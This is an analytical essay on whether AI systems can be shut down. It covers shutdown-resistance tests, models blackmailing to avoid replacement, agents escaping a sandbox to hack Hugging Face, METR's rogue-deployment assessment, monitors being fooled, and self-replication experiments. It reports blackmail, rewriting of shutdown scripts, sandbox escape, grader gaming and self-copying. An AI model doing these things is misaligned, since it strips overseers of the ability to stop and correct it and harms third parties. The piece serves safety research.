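In Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, also from 2025, the model faced replacement rather than an interruption. According to the highlights reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the study gave each of 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal at a fictional company and let it send emails on its own. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that a supervisor is having an affair and is about to shut it down.

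Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. In a version that added a conflict over the model's assigned goal, Anthropic reported blackmail in 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Some models also used blackmail when the only threat was replacement.

Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived. Its researchers had placed the damaging secret next to the news of the shutdown and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. The company also knew of no such case in real use at the time, according to a passage reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The study showed that models would take harmful action to avoid replacement when they had few other options. It can't show how often a working email agent would do so, because few offices would present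 those conditions.

### Newer models

All of those models are now old, and the broadest test of their successors is ShutdownMod, the October 2026 evaluation in which Biyani and colleagues let models check the signature on a shutdown order. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown order into each one, and looked at what the model did next. They used 50 jobs from each of three collections, six wordings of the order, ten positions in each recording and seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials.

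With the signature check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to open-source software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs in a command-line terminal) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials without the check, and another set in which they planted a false order inside a file or query result that the agent had to read. An agent that finds a planted order should keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

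| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped by a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

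The last two columns show a trade-off between obeying real stop orders and ignoring planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed a real order, but it also usually stopped when someone had slipped the order into a spreadsheet. Fable 5 ignored almost all the planted orders and also nearly a quarter of the real ones. Some of what looks like resistance to shutdown is therefore reasonable caution about who sent the order, and giving the model a way to check the sender removes a lot of it.

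Letting models check that an order to stop is genuine doesn't prevent every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the order. These cases made up less than 1% of all orders in those sessions, but doubts about the sender can't explain them. In one run on another set of jobs, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a repair but hadn't yet submitted it.

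The wording of the order also affected whether models stopped. Without the check, models on Terminal-Bench 2 failed to stop in 3.1% of trials when the order came from a human overseer, and in 31.1% when it came with a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text to read and write). Some models seem to have treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. In 77% of the failures without the check, the model kept going without refusing or asking for more time, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

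ShutdownMod measures whether a model obeys a message telling it to stop, and the researchers blocked any further work that a model proposed. A model that talked its operator out of sending the message would get a perfect score. Testers can learn whether a model will interfere with a switch only by putting one within its reach, as two Chinese groups did in late 2026.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model released in October 2026. In 39% of tests with only a bare warning, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The rate was 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Palisade and DeepMind found much the same pattern in 2025.

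Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but had no power to revise, found that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases. The rate was 12% with additional guardrails. The higher figure matters because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so anyone can run it without the guardrails.

The 40% rate is much higher than the rate in ShutdownMod, where V4 Pro failed to stop in at most 8.5% of the trials with a signature check. The model versions may differ, and the tests also differ. One asked the model to stop, and the other let it alter the mechanism that would stop it. Neither rate measures the model's shutdown resistance in general.

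### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without believing it or acting on it. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that the suspicion had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These numbers come from the system card, the test report Anthropic published with the model. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, they don't measure how much better or worse the suspicion made the model behave.

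Good behaviour is much harder to interpret when a model considers that it might be in a test. Suppose a model stops on command in all of 1,000 test runs, but considers this possibility in 96% of them. Only the other 40 runs show what it does when the thought doesn't come up. If it would ignore the order in 1% of such runs, there is still a 67% chance that it would stop in all 40. Testers would need about 7,500 runs in total to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and that assumes the runs without the thought are otherwise typical, which they probably aren't.

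There is some evidence that models now behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In November 2026, the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one environment and did not test shutdown, but a drop that large in a shutdown test would make a model that ignores stop orders look fairly obedient.

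A model that suspects a test *everywhere* would be less of a problem, because it would then behave in real use as it does in tests. The danger comes from a model that can tell the two apart. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models rate how likely various transcripts were to come from an evaluation. The ratings averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat shutdown tests and 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. To those judges, at least, the tests looked no more artificial than real work did. The two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and above, so the results on SWE-chat probably deserve more weight. (The judges were not the models under test, which may have noticed other things.)

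A model that behaves badly may have an excuse if it thought the situation wasn't real. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the DeepMind experiment gives this excuse some support. In 89% of the runs where the model had been told in advance to allow the shutdown but didn't do so at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

But a model can also be wrong about what is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied why the model had attacked real people during an AISI security test in July 2026. In simulated replications, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers,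 and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since an agent that disables a real off-switch leaves its operator without one, even if it thought the switch was part of a puzzle.

Concordia AI warns that V4 Pro often recognised the shutdown test and that its result should be interpreted with care. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports signs of this recognition in 80% of the runs without guardrails. If that figure and the 40% interference rate cover the same runs, the model showed signs of recognising the test in at least half of the runs where it interfered, so suspecting a test did not reliably prevent interference.

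Testers can't simply correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the direction of the effect varies. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was being tested. It resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of those runs, compared with 55% of runs where it said the situation was real. In the maths experiments, a model that took the shutdown for a puzzle had a reason to try to get round it, so suspicion may have made the results look worse than they should.

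### Unfinished work, unclear orders or survival

A model might fail to stop because it is still trying to finish its task, because it can't tell which instruction has priority, or because it has come to value its own survival. The experiments can partly distinguish between these explanations.

A clear, verified order to stop nearly always works, but Kimi K3's postponed shutdown is hard to attribute to confusion about the order. Biyani and colleagues had another AI model sort the reasons given in each failure. On SWE-chat, models put the task first in 26% of failures and cited nearly finished work in another 8%. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the order looked suspicious, although few of those responses used the signature check.

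The reasons models give for not stopping are weak evidence by themselves. About half the failures to stop on SWE-bench came with no reason. In the *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* experiments, one model reported that it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to allow it.

If models valued survival strongly, we would expect them to resist shutdown even with no work left to do, and to resist harder when the shutdown was permanent. The DeepMind experiments found neither. Palisade did see resistance rise substantially in every model it tested when it told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". Its researchers thought the models had probably recognised this as fiction. A reader of the post then reran the test with a prompt that awarded imaginary points for allowing the shutdown. With that prompt, a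 very similar line made no appreciable difference, so any survival drive the models have can't be very strong.

In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to keep *other* models running, and did so more when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation is self-preservation, but the behavior would still matter to an operator who uses one model to supervise or switch off another.

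Unfinished work seems to explain most of the results, and unclear orders seem to make the problem worse. The first explanation also fits another case Fangcun saw. During a long task, V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it, although its own survival was not obviously at stake.

If a model can reach its shutdown script and disables it in 40% of runs, the script is a bad off-switch, whatever the explanation. The explanation matters more for choosing a fix. Clearer orders are an easy way to reduce confusion, as the drop from 39% to 2% suggests. But someone has to write them before the emergency, because an operator who finds an agent deleting customer records will probably type one short line.

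A model that is only trying to finish its work has no reason to resist once the work is done, so resistance should be worst in long tasks, where people increasingly use agents. A model that valued survival could resist at any time. It might also obey every order during testing and resist later, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, and these experiments can't rule that out.

These results matter little for a switch that works without the model's cooperation. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's refusal is only output, which has no effect unless the surrounding program acts on it. ShutdownMod asked the models to end their own work, and Palisade left the shutdown script on a machine the model could change. Operators can avoid both arrangements by keeping the switch on a separate machine that the agent can't access and ending the agent's processes from there.

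## Stopping a system that runs on its developer's machines

Even with the off-switch on a separate machine, a developer has to notice that something is wrong and work out which processes to stop. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox. The company took more than eleven days to notice, and then less than six hours to start shutting them down.

### Levels of intervention

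Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. In *AI Kill Switches*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji look for the equivalent in AI. They describe possible off-switches at many levels, from chips and buildings up to the software through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to carry out a shutdown and may have had no part in developing the system. Interventions at the same level can be narrow or broad. A network engineer can block one address or thousands, and data centre staff can disconnect one chip or all of them.

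The table applies this idea to the code-repair agent from the first section, after it has got out of its sandbox and onto other computers in the company's data centre.

| Level | Who usually holds the switch | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The engineer who started the agent | Nothing, apart from that piece of work |
| Account | Whoever runs the service that the agent is using | All other work on the same account |
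| Credentials | Whoever issued the password or key | Every program that uses the same one |
| Network | The company's network staff or its internet provider | Anything from one connection to all traffic in and out |
| Chip | The data centre's operator | Other jobs on the same chip |
| Data centre | The owner of the building or its power supplier | Everything in the building |

Some of these switches don't stop the agent. If the company cancels a password, the agent keeps running and may have another one. Cutting the network also leaves the agent running, which helps investigators who may want to examine the machine's memory, but the agent can still damage anything on its side of the cut. Ending a session stops only one copy of the agent.

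A company with its own data centre controls nearly all of these switches. Many developers rent at least some of their computers, and the owner of those computers then controls the bottom two levels. Part of OpenAI's research environment, for example, ran on a cloud provider's service. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists some further controls for data centres, including off-switches in the chips, limits on the connections between chips, and ways of telling from outside what kind of work a data centre is doing. Limiting the connections would presumably cripple a large model, which has to run across many chips at once, without affecting small jobs.

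According to Feldgoise and colleagues, anyone ordering a shutdown needs to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who owns the off-switch and how to reach them, and how to check that the shutdown worked. These questions are fairly easy to answer when a customer is misusing a commercial model, and blocking the customer's access may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader interventions at once.

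The broader switches are needed mostly because engineers don't always know exactly where the system is running. If they know which process is the runaway agent, they can end just that process, but if they know only that it is somewhere in the building, they may have to cut power to the whole building. Tracing the system first makes the eventual shutdown less disruptive, but it also gives the system more time to act.

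### Three conditions for a shutdown to work

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are less dismissive of off-switches than their title suggests. They think that switching off is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, such as a model running on known machines. But it depends on three conditions:

1. People recognise the danger in time.
2. They can trace it to components that they can get at.
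3. They can stop it without creating a greater hazard.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because stopping a component does not necessarily stop the process it belongs to. Suppose the code-repair agent has scheduled a program to run every night at two and left a stolen password in a note where other agents will find it. An engineer can identify the right agent and stop it completely by ending its session, but the program will still run at two, and the next agent to find the note will have the password.

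The third condition usually holds for a system in a box, since nobody depends on a system that is only being tested. It is harder to meet once people rely on the system. A hospital that has handed its drug orders to an AI system may have the legal right to switch it off and a technician standing next to the machine, but still not dare to do it because no one on the ward remembers how to do the orders by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallbacks, staff who keep their skills, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. They also point out a problem with running spare copies, the usual engineering remedy. Spares keep the service going when one copy fails, but if the system itself is the hazard, each spare is one more thing to find and stop. Paper drug charts provide a backup without adding to the number of copies.

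They also write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors, including how observable the system's behaviour is and whether somebody has the authority to act. They give no units or formula, so the function is in effect a checklist, though a reasonable one.

### The time budget

The first condition says "in time", which raises the question of how much time there is. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then intervene. For a system on its developer's machines, the sequence has to finish before the system gets somewhere the developer can't reach:

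detection + tracing + decision + execution < time to get beyond reach

The right-hand side depends on what the system is trying to get out. If it is trying to copy its own weights to an outside server, the limit is the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte weights file is 8 trillion bits, so sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 9 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Speed of the way out | Time to send 1 terabyte |
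|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |

If a security team takes eight hours to notice the transfer, four to trace it, two to argue about it and one to cut the connection, its 15-hour response is fast enough to stop it at 100 megabits per second. If the transfer starts on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, the team is too late at 100 megabits per second but still has most of a week at 10. At 10 gigabits per second, people are always too slow, and only an automatic cut-off would help.

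A cap on outgoing traffic, as in Lampson's fallback, is therefore an easy way to delay the file's transfer. The cap has to apply to all routes combined, because an agent with twenty routes at 10 megabits per second each could send the file in about 11 hours. A cap doesn't protect passwords, which are too short for it to delay.

The four steps don't always have to happen one after the other. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anybody understands it, without waiting for tracing and decision. The drawback is false alarms. Anthropic's search of its own records, described earlier, found four cases of unauthorised access in about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 120 million. If a monitor wrongly flagged just one run in 10,000 (an invented but not very demanding figure), there would be about 12,000 false alarms for every real case. If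 people review the alarms, they will soon get used to dismissing them. If a machine acts on them, it will stop a lot of innocent work, which matters little if the work is a test but quite a lot if a hospital depends on it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. The detailed timeline in OpenAI's later technical report makes this incident the best available test of the time budget. The agents had been misbehaving on OpenAI's own machines for some time before the break-in.

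| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. At around this time an internal team sees some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over a shared service for downloading software. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
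| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test runs. |
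| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in, and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the incident public. |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and the alert came eleven and a half days later, on 19 July. Staff were ending the runs five and a half hours after the alert, so about 98% of the delay came before it.

The agents took about 76 hours to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's first secrets, so OpenAI had that long to prevent the break-in. If the alert had come on the first day, the same five-and-a-half-hour response would have been fast enough to stop it.

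Although the response was quick by the standards of most companies, those five and a half hours gave the agents time to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, and to take control of a computer hosting their container. They also created an administrator account, which staff didn't delete until the early hours of the next day.

The agents weren't trying to get their own weights. If they had been, and had found a way to read a one-terabyte weights file, they could have sent it out within eleven and a half days, even at 10 megabits per second.

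### Noticing, tracing and deciding

Tracing was slow partly because each company had half of the evidence. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken in, but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

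By then Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI. The Decoder, a news site, reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had taken at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. According to dates OpenAI has since published, it took twelve days from the July breakout and nearly eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access in May.

A lack of alarms explains only part of the delay. On 27 June the alarm worked. Staff traced it to the right test and saw that agents were leaving one another messages in the shared download service and using it as a route into the rest of the network, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI could have stopped it that day, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

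Staff responded more forcefully on 5 July, but they treated the problem as a broken service. They revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and put the rebuilt service online early on 6 July. The tests started again the next day, and agents found another way to the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board at the time, or didn't see what it meant, though others in the company had known for at least a week. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

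So the June delay happened because OpenAI's staff didn't understand what the alert meant, and the July delay mostly because they didn't notice what was happening. The off-switch didn't cause either delay. When staff decided to stop the runs, the agents couldn't prevent it.

### Who stopped what

Hugging Face detected the intruders on its own servers and stopped them there, with help from open-source models that it ran itself. (It had to, since OpenAI didn't yet know that the intruders were its agents. How to stop a system on somebody else's machines is the subject of the next section.)

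OpenAI's response covered several levels in the table above. Its staff ended the test runs, then shut down six containers that agents had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. They disabled 311 folders in the download service that agents had been using for messages. They blocked the hacking test from running anywhere in the company. They also cut all outgoing traffic from this part of the research environment at first, and began to rebuild the affected cluster of machines from scratch. They moved the agents from containers into small virtual machines to isolate them better. None of the steps OpenAI lists went as far as cutting power to a data centre.

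Ending the runs one by one would not have been enough. On 19 July, agents driven by a different model, in a separate test run, found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to make themselves administrators again. The key and code could preserve the earlier agents' access even after those agents stopped running. Whether a shutdown would last therefore depended on Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between a component and a process.

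OpenAI then shut down the model that had done most of the damage, a research prototype it had never meant to release. By 23 July, staff reported that all work with this family of models had stopped, and they locked down the weights. Two days later, the company ended all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff found one more saved version from the same family, still in light use, and shut it down too.

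The straggler is a small detail, but it bears on the second condition. The whole company was looking for its own models on its own machines that week, and it still didn't find the last one until 29 July. Any developer that wants to be able to switch off a model quickly needs an up-to-date list of where every copy is running.

OpenAI encrypted the prototype and kept it, so the shutdown is reversible. It shut down only one of the two models involved. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a smaller part in the break-in, with its usual safeguards reduced for the test. OpenAI says the incident had no effect on the availability of its products. There are good reasons to treat the two models differently, since the prototype did most of the harm and customers use Sol with its safeguards on. But it was also much easier to switch off a model that only a few of OpenAI's staff had ever used. The incident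 provides very little evidence about the third condition, because stopping the prototype put nobody else at risk.

OpenAI said in its first public statement that it was accepting slower research in exchange for stricter controls. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

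### Shortening the budget

OpenAI's new rules address most of the terms in the time budget. AI monitors now read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, in training and testing, and OpenAI is extending them to every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also developing a way to end a test automatically when no one answers the alarm, and a tool that would let staff halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. It apparently had no such tool in July.

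If everything works as planned, detection, tracing and decision together take about an hour after the monitor notices something, compared with the 76 hours the agents needed to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, and the next one will look different.

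The rule about pausing is probably more useful than the faster alarm. On 27 June, people had an alarm and a fairly accurate explanation of it, but they let the run continue because nothing seemed to require them to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false before continuing, and they couldn't have, because it was true. If there are thousands of false alarms for each real one, the rule will cause many needless pauses, and it may be dropped in the first busy month.

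The July agents were also fairly easy opponents. They were trying to get the answers to a test, and they openly stated what they were doing in their reasoning. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to fool the automatic graders, but found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

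### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The closest thing to a systematic answer is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The report, published in May 2026, two months before the incident at OpenAI, examines whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment". METR defines this as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission".

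Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its unedited written reasoning, and to unpublished information about how the company used and monitored its agents. METR then sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards).

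It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

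In assessing whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR found that they could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. A rogue deployment needs software skills to get started and these other skills to survive, which explains much of the conclusion.

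Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. OpenAI's agents in July closely fit this description.

The evidence on opportunity is the most worrying. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models, because they have to do their hard thinking in writing, while the researcher could plan in private. If the monitors had had access to the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. That is reassuring as long as models need to reason in text that people can read. OpenAI's new rules also depend on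 this, so if it stops being true, detection will get slower at both companies at the same time.

METR's conclusion has a condition in it that is easy to read past. The agents couldn't withstand a *high-priority* effort to shut them down, which leaves open whether a company would make the effort. OpenAI investigated its agents on 27 June and again on 5 July. The first investigation left them running, and the second held them back for less than two days. Once the company treated the matter as an emergency, they lasted a few hours. All of this is consistent with METR's finding, but anyone who had taken the finding to mean that a company will in practice stop its rogue agents would have been wrong for most of July. (Whether those agents counted as a rogue deployment is debatable, since OpenAI had started the test runs itself. It certainly hadn't given them permission to run programs on Hugging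 Face's servers.)

The assessment was also narrow. It covered four American companies over four weeks, and only the agents they used internally, so it doesn't apply to copies that customers or thieves might run elsewhere. METR acknowledges that any company could have dropped out without the public knowing, and that each could remove unpublished information about itself. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solid enough nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, which aren't especially flattering to the companies even without those claims.

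METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its reviews this autumn have been narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had much better access and agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July, but it was about AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI has said that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, will publish their own report on how its agents behaved in July.

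The finding about shutdown therefore describes models that are now at least nine months old. Newer models could be better at stealth, which would make them take longer to detect, and better at hacking, which would let them get out of reach sooner. In July, OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in a single container at Hugging Face to administrator-level control across several of Hugging Face's clusters. Better models also make better monitors, which may speed up detection, but only if the developer runs them. In July, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on its coding agents and mostly didn't cover the research tests.

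## Stopping a system that runs on other people's machines

Hugging Face could stop OpenAI's agents on its own servers because it noticed them, wanted to remove them and had the access to do so, but many cases will be harder.

### Asking somebody else to pull the plug

Suppose the code-repair agent from the first section has copied its weights to a rented server, and its developer knows the address. To get the cloud provider to delete the copy, the developer has to reach the right person, prove that the request is genuine, and explain why the provider should cut off a paying customer. These steps use up some of the time budget described earlier, and the developer has to repeat them whenever the agent copies itself to another provider.

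*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, sets out a series of escalating responses, starting with the developer's own measures. If copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control, the data centre's operator has to shut down the site, but the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. After that, authorities can compel network companies to disconnect the site, but this fails if even one connection remains. The last resort is to cut the electricity.

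In their main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The agent hasn't escaped, but the original developer has no control over it or the machines it runs on.

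Companies can buy off-switches for agents they run themselves, such as Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce business. According to Axios, it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. That should work well for an ordinary agent that has gone wrong, but in the hacking firm's case it would block only the credentials the firm knew about.

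Cutting the power to a data centre may not stop it, because data centres have backup supplies. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They also point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places that could run an escaped copy are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the places that could have produced it. They accept that cutting the power probably won't work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

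### Published, stolen and self-copied models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people lawfully own copies that the company can't recall. It can't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests either, because people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). But a copy on somebody's laptop does nothing until they run it, and most owners use theirs for ordinary work. Authorities would mostly want to stop particular agents that were causing harm, rather than every copy. They could do that, but they couldn't prevent somebody from starting another the next day.

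Someone who steals weights will probably keep only a few copies, because a model is worth more if it stays secret. But the thief wants the system to run, pays for its electricity and may be a government, so those copies are hard to shut down. Making the model corrigible doesn't help, since the thief can decline to stop it. Other people can still arrest, sanction or bargain with the thief, because the thief is a person or an organisation.

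A model that has copied itself onto hijacked computers has no one protecting it, and the computers' owners would delete it if they knew it was there. But Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that people would have to disable every copy. Nobody has a list of the copies, and no single owner exists whom a court could order to stop them all.

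A self-copying agent built on a published model is probably the hardest kind to stop permanently. In some of the experiments that Air and colleagues ran at Palisade Research, the agent noticed that its weights were on Hugging Face and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded them from there instead of copying them from its current machine. So even after defenders had deleted every running copy, anyone with the agent's instructions could start it again from a public download.

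### Whether models can copy themselves

AISI's RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, breaks self-replication into skills such as buying computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computing power) and struggled to copy a model onto a new machine and keep access to it. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to complete all the steps in real conditions.

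Palisade tested the steps together in May 2026. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and the software that runs it onto the server, and get the copy to answer requests. Excluding runs where the model refused, Claude Opus 4 from May 2025 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 succeeded 81% of the time. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These models can't access their own weights, so they copied an open model, Qwen3.5. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of runs on a single data-centre chip.

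Excluding refusals raises the success rate considerably for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in only about 15% of all runs. Refusals are weak protection, though, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and the researchers could avoid these refusals by describing the task differently.

In one run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

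The targets were deliberately easy. Each had one simple flaw, no other defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The agent also knew which machine to attack, and that machine had chips that could run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the real internet is probably the main bottleneck. Finding them matters more than the success rate, because a copy that succeeds in only 6% of attempts, at an hour per attempt, still makes about 1.4 new copies a day, but only if it keeps finding equally easy targets.

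The newest result weakens the assumption that a copy needs an expensive chip. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether small models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process, but *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) points out that the tests were simplified and had some of the security steps removed.

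Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. They think small self-copying systems may be possible soon afterwards. Such systems might take days to double in number, but no one could shut them off from a central point.

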